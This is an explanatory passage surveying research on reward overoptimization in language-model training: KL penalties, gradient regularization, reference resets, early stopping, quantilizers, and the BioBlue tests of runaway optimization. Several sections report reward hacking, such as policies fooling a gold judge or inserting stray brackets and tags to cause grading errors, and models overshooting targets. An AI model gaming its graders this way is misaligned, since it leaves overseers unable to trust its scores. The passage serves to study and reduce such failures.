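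The best-of-n curve, chosen using data up to $n=1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$. Policy size hardly mattered, since the two policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalized policy at a given KL divergence scored the same as an unpenalized one when it reached that divergence during training. The penalty made the gold score settle earlier, so it acted like early stopping. They warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

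At the same KL divergence, penalized policies had higher proxy scores than early-stopped ones but no higher gold scores. In a forum discussion with Gao and colleagues, a reader inferred that a penalty and an early stop must produce different policies, which the gold model happens to score alike. The reader also expected the equivalence to fail for a very accurate proxy, because a higher proxy score would then mean a higher gold score. The tentative reply was that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same divergence, and something odd may happen in the extra steps. Another reader asked for the KL divergence between the two policies, but that figure was not at hand.

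That figure would matter for safety because two policies with the same average gold score could differ a thousandfold in how often they give a rare disastrous response, and an average over ordinary prompts would not reveal the difference. The experiment supports treating a KL penalty and early stopping as interchangeable only for typical quality in the set-up it tested.

### Five KL weights against a language-model judge

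In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-standard design with newer models. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, rated responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those ratings and used their predictions as the proxy reward.

In the KL test, Llama-3.1-8B was trained with GRPO against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gives a score without reasoning first. One run had no KL penalty, and the other four used weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policies showed similar reward hacking at every weight. A larger judge delayed the hacking and raised the peak, but didn't prevent the decline either.

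These weights may have been too small. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group to a standard deviation of 1 before the penalty applies, so a response one standard deviation better than its group's average outweighs about 10 nats of divergence at a weight of 0.1, and about 1,000 nats at 0.001. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the silent teacher, 20 nats over a whole conversation allowed a complete change of behavior. A much heavier penalty would presumably have stopped the hacking by stopping most of the learning, so the sweep does not show whether a weight in between would have been useful.

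The same study exposes a weakness of the gold-standard design. When Liu and colleagues used proxy judges that reason before scoring, the gold judge's ratings kept rising throughout training, but inspection showed that the policies had learned to fool the gold judge as well. Someone who saw only the score curves would have concluded that better judges had solved the problem.

### Steering toward flat regions

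Ackermann and colleagues compared the KL penalty with gradient regularization, which does not tie the policy to its starting point at all. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average proxy reward of the policy with parameters $\theta$. Training maximizes

$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is large where a small change in the parameters would change the reward a lot, so it steers training away from narrow peaks and toward broad, flat ones.

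Their argument for why this helps starts from two nearly identical responses that get very different proxy rewards. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar responses, a gap that large must be an error in the proxy. A policy on a narrow peak produces many such pairs, so the proxy is inaccurate there. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, and it is hard to say what makes two pieces of text "nearly identical". For example, changing one digit can make a right answer to a mathematics problem wrong.

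The method needs a second gradient, calculated at slightly shifted parameters. In one setup, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

The table gives percentages for Qwen 2.5 models. For instructions, the percentage is how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the model's response to a reference response. For school mathematics, it is the share of test problems the model answered correctly.

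| Task and source of reward | Parameters | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
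| Mathematics, language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Ackermann and colleagues stopped the instruction runs early, based on the win rate during training. The runs without a KL penalty still did worse than those with one, by almost 9 points for the larger model, which suggests that the penalty does more than early stopping alone. This is the clearest evidence against extending the 2022 result to other settings, though a noisy stopping signal could account for some of the gap.

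In mathematics, whether the KL penalty helped depended on the reward. When a rule checked the answer and its format, the penalty lowered the smallest model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. When a language model with 1.5 billion parameters graded the answers, training without regularization made the larger policy far worse than it was at the start. The smaller policy learned to add stray brackets and formatting tags that caused grading errors. The KL penalty prevented the worst of this, and gradient regularization worked better.

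Gradient regularization can also keep a policy from getting worse at hard problems. On a harder set of mathematics problems with a rule-based reward, the unregularized policy kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250 but got worse on harder ones. Its accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3%, while accuracy with gradient regularization rose from 15.4% to 16.2% over the same period.

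### Letting the reference policy move

Ackermann and colleagues tested resetting the reference policy on a task of summarizing Reddit posts, using a gold reward model to measure quality. At the same KL divergence from the original model, resets gave a higher gold score than any fixed KL penalty they tried. In theory, however, resetting several times with the same reward leads to the same optimum as one long run with a weaker penalty.

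With resets, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for the open 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. A Pythia model almost three times as large reached 68.5% without resets. The gain was similar for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, but the win rate of the 1.5-billion version fell slightly, from 82.5% to 82.0%. DPO runs gained little or nothing from resets.

Measurements during training suggest a reason. Just after each reset, the gradient grew and the reward climbed quickly. Once the reward had leveled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own summaries, so the next stage began where the reward model was more reliable. Resetting too soon would lose this benefit, because the gradient shrinks mostly after the reward has stopped improving. The formula for the optimum describes only the policy that training would eventually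 reach, so it cannot capture an effect that depends on how training gets there.

A reset with an unchanged reward model keeps all of that model's flaws. Gao and colleagues calculated that also collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model $k$ times along the way would raise the final gold score by $b\,d\log k$, if each new model starts its own curve with the same constants. They had not tested this, and expected the formula to fail for very frequent retraining.

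Another approach moves the reference policy only part of the way. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalize divergence from both the starting model $\pi_0$ and the current policy $\pi_t$. This is the same as a single KL penalty toward a blend of the two:

$$\pi_{\text{blend}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}$$

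With $\alpha=1$ the reference policy stays fixed, and with $\alpha=0$ it resets at every step. With $\alpha=0.5$, a response that has become 100 times as likely as it was under the starting model is about 10 times as likely under the blend as under the starting model, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

If this update is repeated with the same reward and each round reaches its optimum, the logarithm of the density ratio converges to $r(y)/(\alpha\beta)$ plus a constant, which is the optimum for an ordinary KL penalty with weight $\alpha\beta$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the long-run effect is therefore to halve the penalty. Only $\alpha=0$ lets the policy drift without limit.

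He and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 prompts that tested helpfulness, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as judge. Ordinary PPO with a KL penalty beat the starting model 80.9% of the time, and the version with two KL penalties did so 88.4% of the time. Restoring PPO's clipping raised that win rate to 90.4%. In direct comparisons, the two new versions beat ordinary PPO 58.5% and 60.4% of the time.

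They also found higher proxy reward at the same KL divergence, with a gap that widened as the policies moved further. In the 2022 experiments, however, a higher proxy score at equal KL divergence came with no increase in the gold score. The judge's win rates are better evidence, although the policies may have won partly by moving further from the starting model. If so, the fixed penalty had prevented PPO from making useful changes, which is a drawback when the reward model is still reliable at that distance.

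### Tiny clip ranges without a reference policy

Çağatan and Akgün tried training without any reference policy. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability widely, and trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts.

With a KL penalty, training stayed stable at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. With the entropy bonus, all three models soon overoptimized at that rate. Lowering the rate to $10^{-7}$ fixed this for the smallest and largest models, but the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, did just as well without the entropy bonus, so the improvement came from the lower learning rate. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized even at $5 \times 10^{-8}$ and ended no better than it started.

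The KL penalty grows as a policy moves away from the reference policy, which pushes the policy back toward the reference. An entropy bonus gives a larger reward to responses that are less likely under the current policy, so it does not push the policy back toward the reference.

Çağatan and Akgün then tested whether stricter clipping could make up for the missing pull. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, they narrowed the clip range to as little as 0.0001 (0.2 is typical). The updates still grew larger over time, and the policy still overoptimized. If clipping had kept each token's ratio within that range, a token would have needed about 23,000 rounds to become ten times as likely. The ratios almost certainly left the range, which can happen because clipping removes the incentive to move outside it but doesn't prevent the movement.

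This was a hard test, because the entropy bonus rewarded unlikely responses. Reversing its sign, so that training penalized entropy, kept the 1-billion-parameter model stable at the higher learning rate, but not the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Each setting had only one run, and oddly, the middle-sized model did worst. The result is good evidence that a narrow clip range can't replace a reference policy, but weaker evidence about what clipping does under an ordinary reward.

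In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, PPO's built-in restraint on each update slowed the growth of KL divergence. This delayed the decline in gold score but did not prevent it. They report that the restraint appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they did not know why.

### An early-stopping rule with a guarantee

An engineer who watches an evaluation can stop training only after the score starts to fall, and only if the evaluation detects the problem. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for stopping before any decline. The rule applies to decision problems with a finite number of situations and actions, such as finding a way through a grid.

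They describe a policy by a list $\eta$ of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. If $R$ lists the reward for each of these actions, the policy's expected total reward is

$$J_R=\eta\cdot R$$

Moving from $\eta$ to $\eta'$ therefore changes the true total by $(\eta'-\eta)\cdot R_{\text{true}}$. The change is positive whenever the step makes an angle of less than 90° with the true reward, treated as a direction in space. Designers don't know that direction, but suppose they know it lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy reward. In the worst case, it points $\theta$ further away from the step than the proxy does. A step is then sure to improve the true reward only if

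$$\text{angle}(\text{step},\ R_{\text{proxy}})<90^\circ-\theta$$

The angles ignore any part of a reward that makes no difference to the ranking of policies.

The possible lists $\eta$ form a solid with flat faces. Training first moves in the direction that raises proxy reward fastest. When it hits a face, it must move along that face, which turns it away from its original direction, and each further edge turns it more. The rule stops training at the first turn that breaks the inequality. With $\theta=30^\circ$, training may continue while it moves within 60° of the original direction, so each step raises proxy reward at least half as much as a step of the same length in that direction. Going further would lower reward under at least one function that the designers have not ruled out as the true reward.

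Karwowski and colleagues tested many small random problems, with 30,400 data points in all. Without early stopping, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of cases. The early-stopping rule prevented all of these declines, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward. Much of that loss comes from stopping in the four fifths of cases where the true reward would not have fallen, since the rule is designed to cover every reward within the angle.

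This guarantee is in one respect stronger than a quantilizer's, because the true reward never falls. But it requires designers to know how wrong the proxy can be. In the comments on the forum post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, one of the researchers acknowledged that many of the numbers the method uses are "quite hard to approximate". Two rewards can agree on all the behavior seen so far and still have a large angle between them. One disastrous action that the proxy does not penalize could push the angle close to 90°, and the rule would then allow almost no training.

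Engineers may be able to detect reward hacking more easily by monitoring the gradient, which they can measure without knowing the true reward. In a run with a language-model judge, Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient grew steeper as the policy began to hack its reward. They caution that the gradient would be misleading if the policy settled in a flat region where the judge was wrong.

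### Margins in preference training

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for overoptimization in methods that have no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize posts, using DPO, IPO and the hinge loss from SLiC-HF, with seven values of $\beta$ for each. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the data set.

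With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The curve from the 2022 reinforcement learning experiments fit these win rates well. Under weak constraints, most of the largest models did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. Repeated exposure to the same examples can't explain a decline that starts during the first pass.

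IPO was the least prone to overoptimization, and with 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or none. The hinge loss behaved much like DPO, even though it stops pushing once a pair reaches its margin. Part of the reason may be how far away that margin was. Their version is

$$\max\big(0,\ 1-\beta\,\Delta\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' log density ratios. At $\beta=0.1$, the loss reaches zero only when $\Delta$ is 10, after training has shifted the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 22,000. IPO had the same target in these experiments, but it also pulls a pair back when the gap overshoots. Moskovitz and colleagues saw something similar with reward targets, where requiring an exact level worked slightly better than requiring at least that level.

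None of these losses directly limits the probability of responses outside the data. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, in which two labelers disagree about which of the first two is better and nobody evaluates the third. The DPO loss is equally low for a policy that splits its probability between the first two and for one that always gives the third. They also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences of choices. With each of the three losses, both sequences became less likely, and a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the data.

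Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy at ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate. This makes early stopping harder, because an engineer can't tell from those figures alone when to stop. Correcting for length did not solve the problem either, although longer summaries were one of the things DPO exploited.

### Why the studies disagree

The choice of comparison can determine the result. Suppose the gold score follows the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning with $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, with or without a penalty. After 1,000 steps, the unpenalized run has reached a KL divergence of 100 nats, while the penalized run has settled at 25.

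| Point of comparison | Gold score without penalty | Gold score with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 steps | 0.79 | 1.78 |
| At 25 nats | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| At each run's best checkpoint | 1.79 | 1.79 |

The KL penalty appears to more than double the gold score at equal training time, but it has no effect at equal KL divergence or at the best checkpoint. The maximum-entropy experiments mostly tracked runs over training time, the comparison in which a KL penalty helps most. Gao and colleagues compared runs at equal KL divergence, which removes any benefit from keeping the policy closer to its starting point.

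Comparing runs at equal proxy reward is better for detecting hacking, but the difference in their gold scores can also change sign. In the 2022 experiments, a penalized policy reached a given proxy score at a smaller KL divergence than an unpenalized one. This means its gold score is lower than the unpenalized policy's before the gold score peaks and higher afterward.

Differences between rewards explain more of the conflict. Keeping the policy near its starting point mainly slows learning when the reward is a rule that checks the final answer, because such a rule is hard to fool, but it can prevent a collapse when a small, easily fooled language model grades the answers. The helpfulness reward in the experiment with two KL penalties was apparently reliable enough for the policy to benefit from moving further from its starting point.

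The way true reward is measured also matters, because a policy can exploit errors in a gold judge. Checking maths answers by rule largely avoids this problem, so the collapse to 1.9% is more convincing than a similar fall in a judge's ratings would be.

When Gao and colleagues enlarged the policy but kept the reward model the same, the policy's performance peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Larger policies overoptimized less in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, but those used DPO and related methods, in which the policy also serves as the reward model. A larger policy therefore came with a larger reward model, which Gao and colleagues had already found reduces overoptimization. Both results fit the idea that overoptimization depends more on the quality of whatever scores the policy than on the policy's size. This may not hold for far more capable policies, since the largest in either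 study had only 6.9 billion parameters.

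## Tests of whether agents do enough and then stop

The training experiments measured how a policy's true reward changed as it optimized a flawed proxy. They did not test whether the trained model stops when it finishes a task with a natural end. Capping the reward might limit how far training exploits the proxy but still produce a model that keeps working indefinitely.

### What a capped reward teaches

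Alex Turner, who co-wrote the retargetability theorem, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that trained agents do not in general aim at reward. The training algorithm uses reward to decide which behavior to strengthen, and the agent may never represent the reward at all. A basic reinforcement learning update has the form

$$\Delta\theta\ \propto\ A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

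where the gradient points toward making response $y$ more likely and the advantage $A$ sets how strongly to move that way. A reward cap enters this formula only through $A$, so it changes only how strongly training reinforces each response. Training strengthens whatever habits produced the well-rewarded responses, and different habits can produce the same ones.

Suppose engineers train a robot to stack firewood and give it one point per log, up to ten. If each training session lasts ten minutes and a log takes a minute to stack, a robot that stops after ten logs behaves the same in training, and earns the same reward, as one that stacks for as long as it can. If they were left alone for a day, the first robot would still stop at ten logs, but the second would keep stacking until it ran out of time or wood.

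Capping the reward removes the incentive to do more than enough, but a robot may still learn to keep going. In an hour-long session, an uncapped reward would give 60 points to a robot that never stops stacking logs and 10 to one that stops at ten, while a capped reward would give both 10. Early in training, when the robot stacks only three or four logs, it earns more for four than for three under either reward. It may therefore learn that more is better and keep following that rule past ten. Training with the capped reward would not correct this, because extra logs do not lower the score. To teach the robot to stop, the reward has to fall when it stacks too many logs or include a penalty for time and effort.

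### Quantilizers that imitate selected games

Researchers can build restraint into how an agent chooses actions instead of relying on training to teach it. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxy rewards.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | What the proxy maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | Position to the right, at every step | Minus one per step until the finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
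| Hopper, a simulated hopping robot | Average forward lean | Time before the episode ends plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball and let it bounce |

People first played each game, and the number of recordings ranged from 380 for pinball to 3,835 for Hopper. Carey ranked each game's recordings by proxy reward, kept the best fraction $q$, and trained a network to imitate the players in those recordings. The values of $q$ ranged from 0.5 down to 0.01.

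The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the proxy maximizer on all three tasks. Only the Hopper quantilizer with $q=0.01$ clearly beat plain imitation of all the games, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too generous. The ranking of tasks is also the reverse of what we would expect from theory, because the quantilizer's guarantee applies only in Video Pinball, where the hidden part of the reward can't be positive.

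A shortage of data may be part of the explanation. The best 1% of games is about 38 games for Hopper but only four for pinball, which is far too few for a network to approximate the true quantilizer distribution well.

The trained networks also have no score or threshold of their own. If such a network drives to the finish line, it does so because the people it copies did. The experiment supports the claim that using a flawed proxy score to choose demonstrations is safer than maximizing it, but it doesn't involve an agent that recognizes when it has done enough.

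### A random choice among good-looking options

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers agents whose observed reward is sometimes false. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor fails under the shower and then shows the highest possible reading, so a robot that maximizes observed reward would never leave.

Their alternative, which they call a quantilizing agent, explores until it has visited every situation at least once. It then lists the situations where it observed a reward of at least $\delta$, picks one at random, and stays there. Despite the name, it has no trusted distribution of human actions. Its protection depends on the assumptions that few situations have false rewards and many have truly high ones.

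Let $m$ of the $N$ situations have false rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of all situations truly earn $\delta$ or more. The list then has at least $(1-\delta)N$ entries, of which at most $m$ are false, so the expected true reward per step is at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{m}{(1-\delta)N}\right)$$

Setting $\delta=1-\sqrt{m/N}$ maximizes this guarantee at $(1-\sqrt{m/N})^2$. If one situation in a thousand is false, the agent earns at least 0.94 on average, whereas a maximizer that finds the false situation may earn nothing.

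Everitt and colleagues tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One false tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four good tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns how much reward each action leads to and mostly takes the best one. The last column gives the expected result if the agent picks at random among the good tiles and the false one.

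| Good tiles | Q-learning | $\delta=0.2$ | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=0.8$ | One random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four good tiles, the results are close to what a single random pick would give. Individual runs vary a lot around the averages, because each run commits to one tile. Even with four good tiles, about one run in five should end on the false tile and stay there. With one good tile, all three thresholds should produce the same list, because they all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, yet the agent did much worse with the higher ones. The agent in the experiment evidently departed from the ideal design, and Everitt and colleagues do not explain how.

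The agent picks randomly among situations rather than actions, because if nine out of ten actions lead to the shower, an agent that adds randomness to its actions will mostly end up there. For tasks where an agent can't stay in one place, Everitt and colleagues define a more general version that compares every fixed policy, but they consider it unsuitable for practical use. Even the simple agent shows restraint only after exploration, since it first has to try everything, including anything harmful, and the guarantee assumes that no situation is a trap.

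### Aiming at a range

A threshold sets a minimum but no maximum. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a range with both, called its aspiration. The agent has to bring the expected total of some quantity into this range, and it plans with a complete model of its environment.

In one example, a robot should gather between 5 and 7 apples in two rounds. In each round it can rest and get none, pick by hand and get 3, or shake the tree and get 8. The algorithm first works backward from the end to find which totals remain possible after each action. In the last round, the robot can get any average from 0 to 8 by choosing at random between actions.

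| Action in round 1 | Apples now | Possible expected totals |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0 | 0 to 8 |
| Pick by hand | 3 | 3 to 11 |
| Shake the tree | 8 | 8 to 16 |

Next, the robot proposes an action by any method its designers like, including a random draw. Suppose it proposes picking by hand. The target of 5 to 7 fits inside that action's possible totals of 3 to 11, so the robot can take the action with certainty. It gets 3 apples, which leaves a target of 2 to 4 for round 2.

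Suppose the algorithm now proposes shaking the tree, which would give 8 and overshoot. It then looks for an action that would undershoot, such as resting, and mixes the two so that the average stays in the range while the proposed action gets as much probability as possible. Here the robot shakes the tree or rests with probability ½ each, for an average of 4. If the algorithm had proposed picking by hand, the robot would have done it and finished with 6.

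In larger problems, the robot repeats these steps until the task ends. When an action's possible totals don't contain the target range, the algorithm shifts the target range until it fits, shrinking it if necessary. If chance affects what happens next, the algorithm sets a new target for each situation that could arise, so that the targets average out correctly. With several quantities, the ranges become regions in a space with one dimension per quantity, and the algorithm approximates them with simplices (triangles for two quantities).

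Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals always land in the aspiration set if the set was reachable at the start. The proof assumes that the environment is finite and never returns to an earlier situation, and that the agent's model is correct. The result covers only averages. For example, the robot that mixed shaking and resting ends up with either 11 apples or 3, never between 5 and 7.

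For the same reason, an upper limit does not rule out extreme plans. An AI could aim for a probability between 0.95 and 0.97 that one car is pink. If its only plans succeed with probability 0.9 and 0.9999, it must use the more extreme plan at least half the time. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing actions that keep the variance low, which would help with the apples. They also propose avoiding situations from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, and staying near a default policy learned from people. They recommend combining such criteria loosely, with some randomness, because minimizing any one of them would again mean optimizing a flawed measure.

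The single-quantity version computes the policies that minimize and maximize the total, because it needs both ends of each range. The mild agent therefore contains a complete plan for maximizing, and a small change to the program would make the agent carry it out. This is a drawback in a design meant to avoid the weakness of satisficers, which may create maximizers to reach their thresholds. Dima and colleagues' simulations measured how quickly the algorithm finds its reference policies in random environments. They didn't test whether the agent causes less harm than a maximizer when its target is wrong.

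### Language models on tasks with a right amount

Language models learn from human text, in which people routinely stop when they have enough, so the models might do the same without any special design. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this by running Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini through four simulations of 100 steps, ten times per model. At each step, the model received the history so far and a separate reward for each goal, and it replied with one or two whole numbers. The models were not trained on these rewards, which appeared only as text in the prompt.

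In the simplest homeostasis task, the model eats potatoes to keep an internal level near a target. The level also changes at random by between −5 and +3 per step, so eating about one potato a step keeps it steady on average. Each potato earns a point. When the level is more than 10 units from the target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of distance. Both models mostly succeeded, and they had no trouble eating nothing when the level was too high.

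The models did much worse with two independent levels. In one run, GPT-4o mini controlled both levels well at first. By step 62 the second level was 48 units too high, and the model sensibly waited for it to fall. At step 67, with the level still over 30 units too high, it began adding 5 more almost every step, and it finished 131 above the target. At that distance the penalty was 1,310 points a step, while consuming earned only 5. In another run, a model added larger and larger amounts, eventually adding 325 units in one step to a level that was already more than 10,000 too high.

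A third task had no upper target but rewarded balance. At each step, the model divided up to 10 units between two stocks, which started at 110 and 120. The reward for adding to a stock shrank as the stock grew, and a separate penalty rose with the gap between the two. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it put everything into the first stock. The stocks ended at 1,076 and 154. The last 10 units earned less than one point, while the penalty for imbalance at that step was 460.

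The fourth task was to harvest potatoes that regrow faster when more of them remain. GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up and then took too little. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, though it never wiped out the stock. Harvesting too little is also a failure, and a reward cap would not correct it.

### How often, and why

Pihlakas and Kuriakose read the logs by hand and describe the failures as systematic, but they don't give failure rates. Some runs succeeded from start to finish. In comments on *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a forum post about the work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain why averages would mislead. Runs go wrong at different steps and in favor of different goals, so the errors cancel. For example, one GPT-4o mini run ended with stocks of 125 and 1,105. Averaging these with Claude 3.5 Haiku's 1,076 and 154 gives about 600 and 630, which looks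 like excellent balance. This is a good reason not to rely on average levels, but counting failed runs would have avoided the problem.

One extra sentence in the prompt, advising the model to balance the two stocks, improved results a lot. It didn't remove the failures, since the prompt for the GPT-4o mini run that ended at 125 and 1,105 included that sentence. The rewards may also have encouraged excess, because the homeostasis tasks give a point for every unit consumed, without limit, and the prompt asks the model to get the best rewards. A model that followed the penalties properly would still stop, but the prompt asks it to consume only enough while also encouraging it to seek more. A cleaner test would ask a model to hold a level steady and give no points for consuming. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list removing the rewards among their open questions.

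Running out of memory is an unlikely cause, because 100 short exchanges are far from enough to fill either model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Pihlakas and colleagues point to a similar finding from *Vending-Bench*, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business. Every model had runs that broke down, and the breakdowns had no clear connection to when the context window filled up.

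A later abstract of *BioBlue* favors repetition as the explanation for the runaway behavior. After a series of answers such as "0, 5", a model is likely to answer "0, 5" again whatever the current level is. It can also continue a rising series in this way. If this is correct, the models were stuck in a pattern and only looked like maximizers. The abstract concedes that repetition doesn't explain why the runaway behavior appears only with more than one goal, although the single-goal runs also build up a history of answers. The tasks can be solved without the history, so removing it would be an easy test. If the runaway behavior then disappeared, repetition would be the likely cause.

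Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that developers may train models on plain sums of several rewards. Rewards with diminishing returns, like the log-sigmoids that Wang and colleagues added together, favor balance instead. The shape of the training reward might therefore help explain BioBlue's results, but BioBlue doesn't compare models trained on differently shaped rewards, so this remains a guess.

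The results don't show whether the problem is limited to older models. Both models date from 2024 and were the small, cheap versions in their families. The 2026 revision of the paper still reports only these two, though it describes planned tasks, including one where two goods are useful only in equal numbers, like left and right shoes. Larger and newer models may handle all four simulations easily, but success on such simple tasks would be weak evidence of restraint in long jobs where nobody states the right amount.

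### The comparison nobody has run

None of these tests shows how training a capable model on a capped objective affects its later behavior. Carey selected the training data, and the agents of Everitt and Dima have restraint built into their decision rules. BioBlue tested finished commercial models without comparing them to matching versions trained on a different reward.

A direct test would train copies of one capable model on the same tasks, all of which can be overdone. One copy would get an uncapped reward, one a capped reward, and one a reward that falls when the model overshoots. Researchers would stop training when the copies performed equally well, then give them unfamiliar tasks with no reward in view and record how far each copy continued past completion. If the capped copy overshot as much as the uncapped one, the cap used in training would not have limited the agent's behavior.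 If it overshot less, that would be some evidence for the reply to Turner's argument. The copy with the falling reward would show whether a model must be penalized for excess before it learns to stop.

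## How current language models are trained, and what that shows

Published training recipes are weaker evidence than a controlled test, but they show which limits developers use and why. Of these limits, the KL penalty has the longest record. Engineers first adjusted its weight to reach a target divergence, later gave it a small fixed weight, and have now removed it from many recipes in which a program checks the answers.

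### The 2019 controller

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a happy or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize articles. People picked the best of four responses, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices. They then used PPO to train the language model against the reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

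Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence $D_{\text{target}}$ and let $\beta$ adjust itself:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{D_t-D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

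Here $D_t$ is the current divergence. With a target of 10 nats and a policy at 11, the error $e_t$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ rises by 1%. The weight changes by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least about 35 updates. The targets were 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones, both large for a 24-token text. The summarization runs used fixed values of $\beta$, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

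A small fixed weight on the penalty later became the norm, according to Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. TRL, an open training library, has since deleted its version of the controller. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that PPO-based RLHF subtracts the penalty from each token's reward before calculating advantages, whereas the later GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Engineers who use GRPO can therefore drop the penalty by deleting that term, which also removes the need to run the reference policy.

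### Why developers dropped the penalty

Most of the recipes without a penalty train on verifiable rewards. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which a response gets a reward of 1 if a verifier accepts its final answer and 0 otherwise.

*GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on an open-weight Chinese model, states that the model's reasoning training used GRPO without the KL term but gives no reason. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open American model, also describes removing the term, because doing so allows less restricted updates and did not lead to overoptimization. Lambert's lecture adds three recipes from 2026.

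| Recipe | KL penalty | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5, reasoning | None | None stated |
| Olmo 3, verifiable rewards | None | Freer updates, no overoptimization seen |
| GLM-5 | None | Faster improvement |
| Kimi K3 | None, and no reference policy | None stated |
| TMax, agents that work in a computer terminal | None in the final version | Higher reward |

TMax is the most informative of these because its developers, who include Lambert, compared a small KL penalty with none. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. The lower reward doesn't by itself show that the agent did its tasks less well, because a KL penalty is bound to lower the highest reward that training can reach. Whether the agent did worse depends on how reliable the checks were.

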